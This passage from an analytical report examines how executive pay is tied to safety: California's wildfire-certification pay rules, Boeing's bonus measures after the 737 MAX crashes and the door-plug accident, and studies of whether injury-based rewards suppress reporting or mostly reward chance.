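| Salary and other guaranteed cash | Strict limits, with most pay depending on objective measures | The amount |
| Bonus | No guaranteed payments | The weight of safety |
| Long-term pay, such as shares | A significant part of pay, based on long-term performance and value, and held or deferred for at least three years | Whether a safety failure cancels it |
| Perks and other indirect pay | Little or none that conflicts with the interests of shareholders and taxpayers | Which perks qualify |
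| Incentive pay after a catastrophic fire that kills someone | Nothing | Whether to cancel all of it |

The law expressly allows the toughest terms but does not require them. A utility may base all incentive pay on safety, and may cancel all of it if the company causes a catastrophic wildfire that kills someone. The second rule is a gate on both the bonus and the share grant, and would put $14.25 million a year at risk for the executive in the earlier worked example. But a utility could limit the penalty for safety failures to an ordinary scorecard loss and still comply with the wording of the statute, if Energy Safety accepted that the overall structure made safety a priority.

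The legislature also considered PG&E's bankruptcy and wrote that any approved plan to reorganise a bankrupt utility should follow the same pay rules. Otherwise, executives could have emerged from the bankruptcy with contracts that the rules on new and amended contracts were meant to prevent.

A utility that loses approval can't obtain a new certificate. When the CPUC decides, for example, whether customers or shareholders should pay the costs of a wildfire, it presumes that a certified utility acted reasonably. This presumption makes it harder for opponents to put the costs on shareholders. If it reduced the chance that shareholders would bear a $1 billion loss by ten percentage points, it would be worth $100 million to them, far more than the executives' bonuses cost.

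The penalty therefore falls on the shareholders, who elect the directors who set executive pay. This gives the board a strong reason to get approval, but not to propose a more demanding pay structure than the office requires. The office may also hesitate to refuse approval over one doubtful measure in a scorecard, because refusal puts the utility's certificate at risk. The old certificate stays valid while the office considers a new application, so a delay in approval does not immediately remove the protection.

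Energy Safety announced in a notice that it has approved executive pay structures for PG&E, Edison, San Diego Gas & Electric and the much smaller Bear Valley Electric Service. The office says it does not set or approve the actual salaries, so its approval is not a judgement on whether a chief executive earns too much. Customers who object to the amount have to raise that elsewhere.

### Paying for a number or approving a design

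Travis Kavulla described two ways to regulate a utility's safety when he addressed the CPUC about PG&E in April 2019 (Kavulla, 2019, *Travis Kavulla Opening Statement to California Public Utilities Commission on PG&E*). The regulator can involve itself deeply in how the company runs its safety programme, give the company financial incentives to reach safety objectives, or do both. Edison's old scheme relied on financial incentives. The 2019 law combines the two approaches by offering utilities a financial benefit if they accept conditions on how they organise and pay their managers.

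Paying for results let the CPUC interfere less in daily decisions, as it had wanted, and a company usually knows better than its regulator which precautions will prevent the most injuries at the lowest cost. But the regulator then depends on the injury figures that determine the payment. The CPUC acknowledged in 2008 that such incentives required a great deal of trust in a utility's entire management. It relied on that trust at Edison for seven years, with little checking of the injury figures until the company reported itself.

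Approving the design of executive pay removes the payment that a utility could earn directly by reporting fewer injuries, because the certificate depends on the pay structure and the other conditions and is worth no more when the injury rate is good. The office can also review all of executive pay, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests it should, including the shares that reward profit. A regulator that paid for one number would miss those shares. Each certificate lasts a year, so the office can regularly ask for changes to a structure that has worked badly.

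However, the incentive to falsify records shifts from the company to its employees. Executives still earn bonuses for measured results, and they may set the same targets for managers and crews. In the Edison case, investigators identified the staff bonus, not the regulator's reward to the company, as the main motive for hiding recordable injuries. A state office that approves the executives' scorecard could leave a staff bonus plan like Edison's unchanged, because the pay rules in section 8389 cover only executive officers.

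The choice of measures can reduce this risk. A utility can't easily hide a wildfire that burns down a town, and outsiders can check whether it has cleared the trees it says it has cleared. Minor injuries are much easier to leave out. But such fires are too rare to use for rewarding or penalising executives every year, so a scorecard will normally also need figures that the utility collects itself, and somebody has to check them. Section 8389 requires an audit when the office has reason to doubt a utility's quarterly reports on its wildfire plan, but has no similar requirement for the results that determine executives' bonuses.

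## Boeing's pay measures after the 737 MAX crashes and the door-plug accident

Boeing's worst safety failures harm airline passengers, who never appear in the company's injury records. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and led regulators to ground the model. In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. Boeing added safety to its executives' bonuses after the crashes, gave it far more weight after the door-plug accident, and reduced that weight a year later.

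### Bonuses before and after the crashes

At the time of the crashes, Boeing's annual bonus score did not measure safety or quality. The company first added an operational element in 2021, according to its *Proxy Statement* for 2026.

The board's earlier changes were outside the formula. In 2019 it created an Aerospace Safety Committee, which the compensation committee began consulting when judging each executive's safety record. In 2020 the board extended its clawback policy to executives who break a rule, or negligently supervise someone who does, if the violation makes Boeing's products less safe and could seriously harm the company, its customers or the public. Boeing can therefore take back pay after a safety failure even if its accounts were correct. The mandatory US rule does not require clawback in that case.

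A clawback is a much weaker deterrent if executives expect their next employer to make up the loss. When Jesus Malave joined Boeing as finance chief in 2025, Boeing paid him $7 million in cash to offset shares that his previous employer had clawed back. Boeing's account does not link that clawback to safety.

After Boeing added product safety to its bonus formula, the measure made up only about 4% of the 2022 bonus, according to an expert panel that Congress had ordered in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, published the panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, in February 2024. Product safety was one of five operational measures and contributed 5 of the 116 points in the total score. On a target bonus of $3 million, 5 points are worth $150,000.

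The 2022 share awards also had a safety condition, which executives could meet just by attending a training course on Boeing's safety management system. The system is the company's process for finding hazards, assessing the risks and checking the safeguards.

### Calhoun's award for returning the 737 MAX to service

David Calhoun became chief executive in January 2020, while the 737 MAX was still grounded. The board offered him $7 million for completing a list of goals by the end of 2023, including the aircraft's safe return to service. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020.

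Calhoun still received nothing, because the list also required Boeing to get a new jet, the 777X, into production and service. The company had delayed the jet's debut to 2025, as Isidore reported in *Boeing CEO Calhoun just missed out on a $7 million bonus*. Boeing said it had achieved most of the goals or was on track to, but the award required meeting all of them.

The 737 MAX part of Calhoun's award depended on the FAA's decision to let the aircraft fly again, not on a company figure he could improve. But it gave him a personal stake in getting that decision quickly, and it rewarded the aircraft's return regardless of its safety record afterwards. He hardly needed another reason to end the grounding, which was already costing shareholders heavily. The 777X goal created a similar problem, because it rewarded getting a new aircraft certified by a deadline.

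### The changes of 2024

Calhoun told the board after the door-plug accident that he didn't want his $2.8 million cash bonus for 2023, and the board agreed, according to Fortune (2024). His reported pay for the year still rose by 45%, and the proxy adviser ISS urged shareholders to reject it, as Fortune reported in May. The bonus he gave up was small compared with his 2023 share award of $21.25 million.

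Boeing's compensation committee began reviewing the bonus plan in January 2024, and *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (Dunshee, 2024) reproduces the resulting changes. In 2023, each of Boeing's three business units was scored 75% on financial results and 25% on operations. For 2024, the commercial aircraft unit's weights changed to 60% operational and 40% financial, while the defence and services units kept the old weights. The operational part of the score in all three units consisted entirely of safety and quality goals.

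Executives who worked across the whole company received the average of the three scores, so safety and quality made up about 37% of their score (the average of 60%, 25% and 25%). This share was much higher than at BP, and it came with a smaller reward for financial results, which is the remedy implied by Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

An opinion piece in the NZ Herald argued that the board was in effect admitting an earlier failure by changing the criteria only in 2024. A 4% weight for product safety supports this criticism, although the board could respond that it had added an operational element in 2021.

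Boeing also attached a safety condition to the performance shares, which made up 55% of the 2024 share awards. Executives had to complete two tasks by the end of that year:

- design and run an employee survey on how well the safety management system had taken hold
- set limits for the 737 and other production lines that determine when an aircraft needs a safety risk assessment before it can move on

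Finishing in 2025 would cut the payout by 25%, and finishing later would eliminate it. Calhoun's award was worth $13.25 million. Assuming the shares otherwise paid at target, a one-year delay would have cost him about $1.8 million and a longer one about $7.3 million. The Aerospace Safety Committee oversaw progress, and the compensation committee certified completion.

Executives met the condition by running the survey, whatever the answers were. That was easy to do, but paying for favourable answers would have given managers a reason to press staff for them. The condition also could only reduce share payouts already earned through Boeing's cash flow. If cash flow over the three years falls below the minimum for any payout, executives get nothing from the shares, so missing a safety deadline costs them nothing more.

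The board also cut the value of every senior executive's 2024 share award by about 22%, the fall in Boeing's share price between the accident and the grant date. It described this as holding leaders accountable. Calhoun's target award fell from $17 million to $13.25 million. But at the lower share price, $13.25 million bought about as many shares as $17 million would have bought before the accident. The cut prevented executives from gaining extra shares because of the accident, but it did not reduce the number they would have received if the accident had not happened.

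### What Boeing paid for 2024 and 2025

The commercial and defence units both scored zero for 2024, according to Boeing's *2025 Investor Update* (2025). Services scored 56%, which made the average 19%. If the commercial score was a simple weighted sum, neither the safety and quality goals nor the financial goals added anything to it. Alternatively, the committee may have overridden the formula and set the score to zero.

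Calhoun, who left as chief executive in August 2024, received no bonus for the year. The average score would have earned him about a fifth of his target, so something other than the three unit scores must have reduced his bonus to zero. The senior executives whose individual pay Boeing reports received an average of 14% of target.

For 2025 Boeing replaced the three scores with one for the whole company. Financial results counted for 80% of it, and safety and "execution" together counted for the other 20%. Execution covered progress on new aircraft and meeting commitments to customers.

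| Year | Weight of safety in the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | None | No safety payout possible |
| 2022 | About 4% of the bonus paid | Company score of 116% |
| 2024, commercial unit | 60%, with quality | 0% |
| 2024, company-wide executives | About 37%, with quality | Average score of 19%, nothing for Calhoun |
| 2025, all executives | Part of 20%, shared with execution | Company score of 131% |

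Boeing argues that a single score unites executives and more than 100,000 employees around the same priorities. A defence manager now loses money when the commercial unit does badly, which might encourage the units to help each other. But for the head of commercial aircraft, safety and quality fell from 60% of the unit's score to less than 20% a year after the door-plug accident.

The new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, earned a bonus of $3.93 million for 2025 against a target of $3 million. His target payment for safety and execution together was $600,000. A 3.4% rise in the value of his $17.5 million long-term award would make up for losing the entire $600,000.

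The 131% score is a weak measure of safety. Safety and execution could contribute at most 40 points, so at least 91 came from financial results. Ortberg would have received at least 91% of his target bonus even if the committee had scored safety and execution at zero.

Boeing's long-term awards have also moved away from safety conditions. More than half of the 2025 award consisted of share options that gain value only if the share price rises by over 20%. An option holder benefits from a large rise in the price but can lose no more than the option itself if it falls, so options reward risk-taking more than ordinary shares do. In 2026 Boeing replaced the options with awards based on cash flow, shareholder return and continued employment, none of which includes a safety measure. Executives must keep one fifth of the 2026 award for two years after it vests, so a fall in the share price can reduce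 the value of that part for five years. This gives them some reason to care about defects that take years to appear.

An accident can also reduce executives' pay through financial targets, without any safety measure. The performance shares granted in 2023 paid nothing because Boeing missed its cash flow goals for 2023 to 2025. The company blamed the slowdown in production after the door-plug accident, a strike in 2024 and trouble with fixed-price contracts. Performance shares made up 55% of the chief executive's 2023 grant and had a target value of about $11.7 million, far more than any annual safety payment. In this case the harm to the business came within the three-year period, but a design flaw that stayed hidden for ten years would not have affected these payments.

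### What the new figures count and who checks them

The 2024 goals for the commercial unit included less rework, fewer employee injuries and less "traveled work", which is work that is unfinished when an aircraft moves to the next station and that others must complete out of sequence. Traveled work contributed to the door-plug blowout, according to the trade publication AJOT. Another goal was to deliver 737 MAX aircraft built before 2023. Finishing these aircraft properly improves quality, but delivering them also brings in cash, so this goal partly overlapped with the financial measures.

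For 2025, Boeing used six indicators that it had developed with the FAA. The table also lists ways each indicator could improve without making an aircraft safer.

| Indicator | What it measures | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | Whether workers can do their jobs | Managers make the assessment easier |
| Escape rework hours | Time spent fixing defects passed on by suppliers or earlier workshops | Inspectors record fewer defects |
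| Supplier shortages | Missing parts | Slower production reduces demand for parts |
| Rework hours per aircraft | Time spent redoing work | Workers leave faults alone or fix them off the record |
| Travelers at rollout | Jobs unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory | Staff sign off incomplete jobs |
| Ticketing performance | Quality at the last stage before the airworthiness certificate | Problems go unrecorded until after delivery |

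The committee also considered the employee injury rate and progress on Boeing's safety and quality plan. It gave none of these goals a fixed weight and set the score by judging them together. This makes it harder for executives to focus on one easy goal, but outsiders can't calculate how much each goal counted.

Boeing's financial goals already reward reducing rework, because rework costs money. Boeing makes this argument too, listing first-time quality and safety among the drivers of cash flow, earnings and revenue. But the financial goals don't reward catching a defect that costs less to miss than to fix, at least until the defect causes a problem.

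All six indicators concern production, but the 2018 and 2019 crashes arose largely from the design of the 737 MAX's flight-control software. A factory could build an aircraft with flawed software exactly to plan, with no rework or unfinished jobs, and score perfectly. The expert panel also found weaknesses on the design side. Boeing had dispersed its human-factors specialists, who study how pilots and other people interact with equipment, and pilots' views did not consistently reach top decision-makers. Better production figures would not show whether Boeing had corrected either problem, just as BP's low injury rate did not show whether it had maintained its pipes.

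The compensation committee received its progress updates directly from the chief executive, whose own bonus depended on the score. Other checks come from the Aerospace Safety Committee, which advises on safety, and the FAA, which follows the indicators. Boeing has also introduced unannounced quality audits at five commercial sites, according to its safety report for 2025, but the auditors work for Boeing and their bonuses may also depend on the company score, as those of more than 100,000 employees do.

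### What the expert panel said about incentives

The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven staff surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews. It made 27 findings. Those on pay dealt with engineers and inspectors, and none of the 27 concerned executive bonuses.

The FAA lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, inspect work and perform other checks on its behalf. They must do this independently, but Boeing pays them. Boeing had reorganised the group to protect them, and the panel thought the new structure was better, but managers could still retaliate through salaries or the rankings that determine who is furloughed first. Supervisors with power over engineers' pay and careers also took part in the annual audit of how those engineers performed their FAA duties. The panel recommended considering whether to remove these supervisors from the audit.

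Tying a chief executive's bonus to safety can do little to protect an engineer who expects a smaller raise after refusing to approve a design. The engineer loses money for doing what the safety system requires, and this can happen even if no bonus formula penalizes the refusal.

The panel also found that employees at all levels knew little about Boeing's safety metrics. This weakens the case for tying the whole workforce's pay to them, because people can't respond to a metric they don't know about. A single mechanic also has almost no influence on a company-wide score.

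### Rewards for reporting

Factories discover many safety problems only if the person who made or saw a mistake reports it. Boeing opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up in 2019, but the panel found that employees doubted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. The panel couldn't confirm that managers recorded and resolved these concerns systematically. Some managers who might investigate a report also made decisions about pay and discipline, which made some employees afraid to speak up.

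Aviation partly addresses this problem through the Aviation Safety Action Program, under which the FAA, an employer and often a union agree to keep employees' reports confidential and not to punish people for them. Boeing had such an agreement with its machinists' union in Washington state, but some of its sites were not covered. The panel recommended extending the programme to every site and noted that such reporting had proved useful at other companies.

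This kind of protection removes much of the fear of punishment, but not a financial motive to stay silent. If a bonus falls whenever the number of reported errors rises, a mechanic who reports one still costs colleagues money, as an injured worker did at Edison. The count is also hard to interpret. If reports at a site rise from 200 to 300 a year, the site may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have begun to trust the reporting system.

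Paying for each report solves this problem but encourages trivial ones. A bonus could instead depend on how quickly and how well managers deal with reports, as judged by someone outside their chain of command. The panel found that Boeing did not consistently tell employees what had happened to their reports, and that missing or late feedback threatened the safety programme's survival. Paying managers to investigate and answer reports would address that. If the company also checked that employees still felt free to make reports, managers couldn't earn the bonus by discouraging them.

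### Pay and closer regulation

As Boeing changed its pay measures, the FAA supervised the company much more strictly. After the door-plug accident, the agency temporarily grounded affected aircraft, opened an investigation and blocked Boeing's planned increase in 737 MAX production. It later accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and said it was tracking each one, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

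In 2025 Boeing reported that the 737 production line was stable enough to build aircraft faster, and the FAA returned to Boeing limited authority to issue airworthiness certificates. The company delivered 600 commercial aircraft, the most since 2018. These are signs of progress, but they don't show that the bonus caused it. Boeing used the same six indicators to set bonuses and to judge whether it was ready to raise production. Faster production is worth far more to the company than the safety part of its executives' bonuses, so even without that payment, managers had a strong reason to improve the indicators or make them look better than they were.

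The available documents show no effect of pay on safety that can be separated from the effect of closer regulation. Boeing's commercial and defence units could be compared, because safety and quality counted for 60% of the commercial unit's score in 2024 and only 25% of the defence unit's. But this difference lasted only one year, a strike disrupted production during that year, and the FAA's new restrictions fell on the commercial unit.

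## What studies across many companies find about underreporting and effect

Boeing's bonus plan and its regulation changed at the same time, so its record can't show what the pay changes achieved. Studies of many companies allow better comparisons, but most measure safety with injury records that the companies keep themselves. A bonus that leads people to report fewer of their injuries changes those records in the same way as one that makes the work safer. Most of the evidence on reporting comes from the often small rewards given to ordinary workers, so it applies only loosely to executive pay.

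### Do workers' rewards suppress reports?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found very little research on this. GAO staff searched more than 600 abstracts for *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) and kept 26 sound studies from 2001 to 2011. Six of these evaluated incentive programmes, but only two of the six looked at whether workers reported their injuries, and both found no effect on reporting.

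Those two studies are weak evidence that bonuses are harmless. Only one tested "rate-based" rewards, which workers get for a low injury count. It surveyed nurses in two states about how often people in their workplaces reported injuries. The other tested "behaviour-based" rewards, which workers get for actions such as suggesting safety improvements. Both relied on workers' impressions of reporting.

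Three other studies found that programmes reduced injuries, but the studies used recorded injury rates and did not measure changes in reporting. One of them found lower injury rates with behaviour-based rewards but no effect from rate-based ones. If rate-based rewards had suppressed many reports there, the recorded rate should have fallen.

GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and officials from universities, unions, employers' groups and government. Several thought rate-based rewards could discourage workers from reporting injuries, especially when the injury is easy to hide, the reward is large or a whole team would lose it. Some explained that the research is limited because researchers usually can't see workers' medical records, so they can't identify people who were hurt but didn't report it.

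A later survey asked about rewards and punishments separately. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, gave an anonymous questionnaire to 1,020 apprentices at three union training programmes around St. Louis and Chicago. Of those they approached, 85% took part. The apprentices estimated how often people reported injuries at their current site. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that frequent reporting was as common at sites with the practice as at sites without it.

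| Practice at the current site | Apprentices with this practice | Share who said people reported injuries always or mostly | Ratio, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline for injured workers | 70 | 24% | 0.51 (0.34 to 0.78) |
| Rewards to individuals for no injuries | 138 | 56% | 1.23 (1.04 to 1.46) |
| Rewards to groups for few injuries | 84 | 57% | 1.26 (1.03 to 1.53) |
| Rewards to supervisors for few injuries | 58 | 47% | 1.00 (0.75 to 1.33) |
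| Drug tests after an injury | 470 | 50% | 1.14 (0.99 to 1.30) |

Frequent reporting was about half as common where employers disciplined injured workers. It was slightly more common where workers could win rewards, contrary to what critics of rewards would predict. But rewards probably don't encourage people to report injuries. Sites that offered them also tended to have safety coaching, so they may have been better organised. The survey had too few people in each combination of practices to separate the effects.

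The result for supervisors is the most relevant to executive pay, because supervisors, like executives, can pressure others not to report. But it is based on answers from only 58 apprentices, and the range includes a 25% reduction in reporting and a 33% increase.

Fear of losing work seems to contribute more to underreporting than prizes do. In a study by Lipscomb and colleagues, 150 apprentices knew of co-workers who used private health insurance for a work injury instead of claiming workers' compensation. Of these apprentices, 64% said that people who claim are unpopular with employers or risk being laid off, while 37% mentioned discipline or lost prizes. One apprentice wrote that prizes were the only thing that made people try harder to be safe. Another described crews hiding injuries to get a bonus after 100 days.

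Interviews in coal mining give clearer examples of suppression. Peters and Kosmoski, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, describe its visits to five underground mines between 2009 and 2012. Four of the mines offered every miner money or goods if nobody reported an injury over a set period, such as a month. One miner recalled that people had broken a leg and a foot during a shift's streak of more than 500 days without a reported injury. The miner said they had a day to see a doctor and then came back to work, sitting in the office if they couldn't do their jobs.

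All five mines also paid bonuses for producing more coal, and one offered two equal bonuses for moving its longwall mining equipment. Miners got one for finishing within a set number of days and the other for finishing without a lost-time injury. One miner thought management never expected to pay the safety bonus, because such moves rarely happen without an injury. Miners had a reason to hurry, which could cause injuries, and a reason to hide any injuries that resulted.

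The interviews show that some miners hid injuries, but not how many, and they don't compare reporting at mines with and without the bonus. Only 45.7% of the 1,356 miners who answered the institute's questionnaire agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation against people who raised concerns. Miners who fear retaliation might not report injuries even without a bonus.

The size of the reward may explain why surveys find little effect while investigators at Edison found a strong one. In GAO's survey of manufacturers, 57% of those with rate-based programmes gave meals as rewards and 53% gave money. In *Viewpoint*, an article for personnel managers, Fitzpatrick suggests that most employees would report an injury even if it cost their department a pizza party, but asks whether they would if it cost them their annual bonuses. Researchers can't answer that question with surveys that count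 both simply as "rewards".

### What comparisons with medical records show

A better test would compare injury logs with medical records and check whether more injuries are missing where bonuses are at stake. OSHA did part of this in an audit programme that began in 2009, in which inspectors compared logs with medical records and interviewed workers, managers and first-aid staff. By October 2011 they had visited 264 worksites, and almost half had errors that would have changed the injury rate OSHA used to choose sites for inspection. The most common mistakes were fairly minor, such as a wrong number of days off work.

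Three quarters of the audited sites had an incentive programme, a disciplinary policy or drug tests after injuries. GAO estimated that 75% of all US manufacturers had at least one of these practices, so the audits do not show a link between the practices and bad records. OSHA did not choose the sites to represent the whole country, and its inspectors did not consistently consider incentives.

Many injuries are missing from official figures for various reasons. Peters and Kosmoski cite research from 2004 and 2006 suggesting that government databases omit about 60%. If that is right, a small change in reporting can have a large effect on a bonus. A company with 100 injuries would normally record 40. If it recorded 36 the next year, its recorded injury rate would fall by 10% even though as many people were hurt.

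Companies also have reasons other than bonuses to want a low injury rate. Many insurers use injury rates to set workers' compensation premiums, and customers ask for them before signing contracts. GAO estimated that 38% (range 24% to 55%) of contract manufacturers whose customers had asked for their injury rates ran rate-based reward programmes, compared with 13% (7% to 23%) of those whose customers had not asked. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that customers may be encouraging the programmes, and that a study which blames all unreported injuries on bonuses would overstate the effect of bonuses.

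### What US regulators allow

OSHA has never banned rewards for low injury counts outright. But in June 2011 it barred them at worksites in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. One regional office estimated that almost 20% of its participants were breaking the new policy. In March 2012 the agency told its staff that programmes that discourage workers from reporting injuries might violate whistleblower and record-keeping laws. Later that year the logistics company Exel agreed in a settlement with OSHA to change its incentive programme and its injury records, according to SHRM, an association of personnel managers.

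A 2016 OSHA rule requires employers to have an injury-reporting procedure that would not discourage a reasonable employee from reporting, and forbids them to retaliate against people who report. Some employers thought the rule threatened every programme that ties rewards to reported injury rates. In October 2018 OSHA told its regional offices that such programmes were permissible. An employer can withhold a bonus after a reported injury if it takes adequate precautions, such as rewarding people who identify hazards, training staff in their right to report and checking whether they feel free to report.

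Employers have a reasonable case for this more lenient approach. Peters and Kosmoski acknowledge that group rewards can encourage miners to watch out for one another and fix hazards, and they cite a 1987 study in which rewards improved safety at mines. They recommend smaller bonuses based on precautions instead of abolishing bonuses. Only one of the five mines they describe had a systematic programme of that kind.

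The 2018 position depends on employers checking honestly whether their workers feel free to report injuries. The carpenters' survey suggests that such a check might find many who do not, since 22% of the apprentices felt they could not report an injury without worrying about their jobs, and another 14% were unsure.

### How much of an injury rate is chance

At most companies, the injury rate is a doubtful basis for a bonus even when every injury is reported correctly, because so much of its yearly change is luck. For example, a company with 25 recordable injuries in 10 million hours, the work of about 5,000 people, has a rate of 0.50 per 200,000 hours. If injuries happen independently, its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.74.

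Suppose the board sets a target of 0.45, a 10% improvement. The company meets it with 22 injuries or fewer. The table shows how often companies of three sizes would meet the target, all with a previous underlying rate of 0.50.

| True change in safety | 500 workers | 5,000 workers | 50,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% worse | 48% | 17% | Under 1% |
| No change | 54% | 32% | 6% |
| 10% better | 61% | 51% | 52% |
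| 30% better | 74% | 88% | Over 99% |

At the company with 5,000 workers, executives who change nothing meet the target in about three years out of ten, and those who achieve exactly what the board asked for miss it about half the time. At the smallest company, the result is almost no evidence of what anyone did.

Leaving three injuries out of the record lowers the count from 25 to 22, just as preventing them would. In the worked example at the start, the chief executive's safety payment was $337,500, so under an all-or-nothing plan each of those three injuries would be worth $112,500. Most plans pay on a sliding scale, which reduces the gain from moving just past the target but still rewards luck. Measuring over three years lowers the chance of an undeserved payment from 32% to 19%, and people would have to hide eight injuries to get the count from 75 to 67.

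Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) studied the recordable injury rate in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, using records from ten construction organisations and the same kind of calculation. Their formula gives a range of 0.34 to 0.74 for the company above, almost the same as the range from the exact method. They calculate that a company with a rate of 1.0 would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 workers for a year, to report that rate accurately to one decimal place.

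They also fitted statistical models to 15 years of monthly records and tested how well past rates predicted later ones. They concluded that the rate was "96-98% random" and had reasonable predictive power only with at least 100 months of data. That is more than eight years, while most share awards vest over three. They wrote that a company that uses the rate to judge performance is probably rewarding random variation. Several of the researchers had used the rate as a measure of safety in their own earlier work.

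The study reports 3.26 trillion hours of work, which would require ten organisations to employ more than 100 million full-time people between them for 15 years. The true figure may be in the billions, and the error makes the rest of the analysis harder to trust. The 96% to 98% describes how rarely the best model predicted the observed rate. It doesn't mean that luck explains nearly all of a large, lasting improvement at a big company, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

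Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between the injury rate and deaths. Deaths are so rare that a study of ten organisations could easily miss a modest link, but the finding fits the disasters at Texas City and in the Gulf of Mexico. The Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without a lost-time incident when it exploded, according to NACD, the US association of company directors. Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen argue in *Risky Rewards* (2015) that bonus schemes in hazardous industries need to address major accidents as well as injuries to individuals.

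CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR* lists replacements that the same research group has since worked on. One is an assessment of whether safeguards are in place wherever workers face high-energy hazards, such as heavy loads or live electricity. Assessors can observe as many tasks as they like. If they check 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and find safeguards at 80%, the true share is probably between 77.5% and 82.5%. A company with 25 injuries can't measure its injury rate nearly that precisely. But the calculation assumes that assessors choose tasks at random and record what they see, and a bonus gives managers a reason to interfere with both.

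### Executives' safety pay and injury rates

The largest study of executives' pay contracts in the United States covers safety as one of several goals that companies tie to pay. For *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance*, Michaely, Schmid and Wang (2024) collected 52,690 proxy statements from 2006 to 2021. They used software to find those likely to mention environmental or social goals, then read 30,314 discussions of pay from 2,808 companies by hand. Employee safety appeared in 44.3% of the yearly pay plans that had such goals.

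The researchers call a plan explicit if it has at least one numerical target and a formula linking that target to pay. Plans with only general goals, or in which the board decides what a result is worth, are implicit. For each goal that companies can measure precisely, the researchers compared results at companies with explicit targets, implicit targets and no targets. They measured climate results by greenhouse gas emissions relative to company size, and employee safety by the incident rate.

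Explicit plans were associated with better results on measurable goals, while implicit plans made no difference. Companies with explicit emissions targets, for example, had 20% lower emissions for their size. The researchers recommend precise targets and direct formulas for goals like incident rates. Only 41% of the plans in the measurable group were explicit, so by these results most boards were using the kind that made no difference.

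This study is the best evidence in favour of safety-linked executive pay, but it has a serious weakness because it relies on the incident rate, which many explicit plans reward. The study would have found the same result if executives with a formula pressed managers to leave injuries out of the records and those without one did not. A fall in deaths, hospital admissions or independently audited injuries would be much more convincing.

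*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper presented at an accounting conference in January 2022, also found fewer injuries at companies that tied managers' pay to safety. It found more injuries where managers' bonuses were more sensitive to company performance. Injuries also rose at companies that moved to majority-independent boards after a US governance law, and these boards were less likely to tie pay to safety. But *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024), a summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog by researchers of their own work, reports that greater board independence improved safety, especially where companies faced more lawsuits or media coverage. The two studies disagree about the direction of the effect, which is a reason for caution about findings from this kind of data.

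Companies often start paying for safety after things go wrong, as BP and Boeing did, which also makes the effect of the pay harder to measure. Suppose a company that averages 25 injuries a year has 35 in one year by chance, and its board responds with a safety bonus. The next year it will have about 25 again, a 29% improvement that the bonus did not cause. Among 300 such companies, about ten would have 35 or more injuries in a given year by chance, so a study could easily include several.

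Michaely and colleagues reduced this problem for their overall results by comparing each company with itself over time. Ratings of environmental and social performance improved gradually after a company adopted such pay, and had not been improving beforehand. That makes it less likely that boards adopted the pay because they expected better results, though the researchers accept that they can't prove the pay caused the improvement. Ratings also change more slowly than injury counts, so this check is less likely to detect a sudden bad year for injuries.

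Companies that tie executive pay to safety may also have stronger reasons than others to prevent injuries. Sustainalytics' *The state of pay* (2020) counted 232 companies worldwide with some environmental, social or governance measure in executive pay, and at 153 of them the measure concerned workers' health and safety. The firm noted that injuries cost money through closures, delays and lawsuits, so these measures often serve profit. A company where injuries are especially expensive might both adopt the bonus and improve its equipment, and a study could then credit the bonus for a drop in injuries that the equipment caused.

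International research is broader but provides less evidence about injuries. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023) examined 4,395 listed companies in 21 countries from 2011 to 2020. Companies that added an emissions measure to executive pay later reduced their carbon dioxide emissions. Those that adopted any environmental, social and governance (ESG) measure improved their ESG ratings but not their financial performance. Larger companies, heavier polluters and companies whose competitors already used ESG measures were more likely to adopt them.

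The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made the main argument against tying pay to social goals in 2022. As Cohen and colleagues summarise it, executives with influence over their boards can use these goals to disguise excessive pay, because outsiders find the results hard to measure and verify. The evidence partly supports this. Cohen and colleagues found no link between such goals and unusually high pay for chief executives. Michaely and colleagues found that pay was about 6.4% higher at American companies with implicit plans for goals that are hard to measure, although their results were no better. They found no difference in pay at companies with other kinds of plan.

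Safety goals with a formula therefore seem less open to this objection than goals like "talent management". But even with a formula, a board that wanted to pay its chief executive more could choose a target the company would often meet by chance alone. In 2021, more than 70% of the companies with environmental or social goals met or exceeded all of them. These goals contributed an average of $407,000, or 4.3%, to the chief executive's pay.

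### Injuries and the rest of executive pay

Several studies examine financial incentives that compete with safety. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) found more workplace violations, including breaches of health and safety law, at companies whose chief executives held shares and options that become more valuable when the share price is more volatile. Executives with many options are typically in this position.

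Chircop and colleagues used 17,831 yearly records from 1,916 US companies between 2000 and 2018. They counted violations using penalties imposed by more than 40 federal agencies and the Justice Department, so a company can't reduce the count just by leaving an injury out of its log. They traced the link to heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending. The average penalty was $148,000 a year per company, far too little to offset the value of a large option grant.

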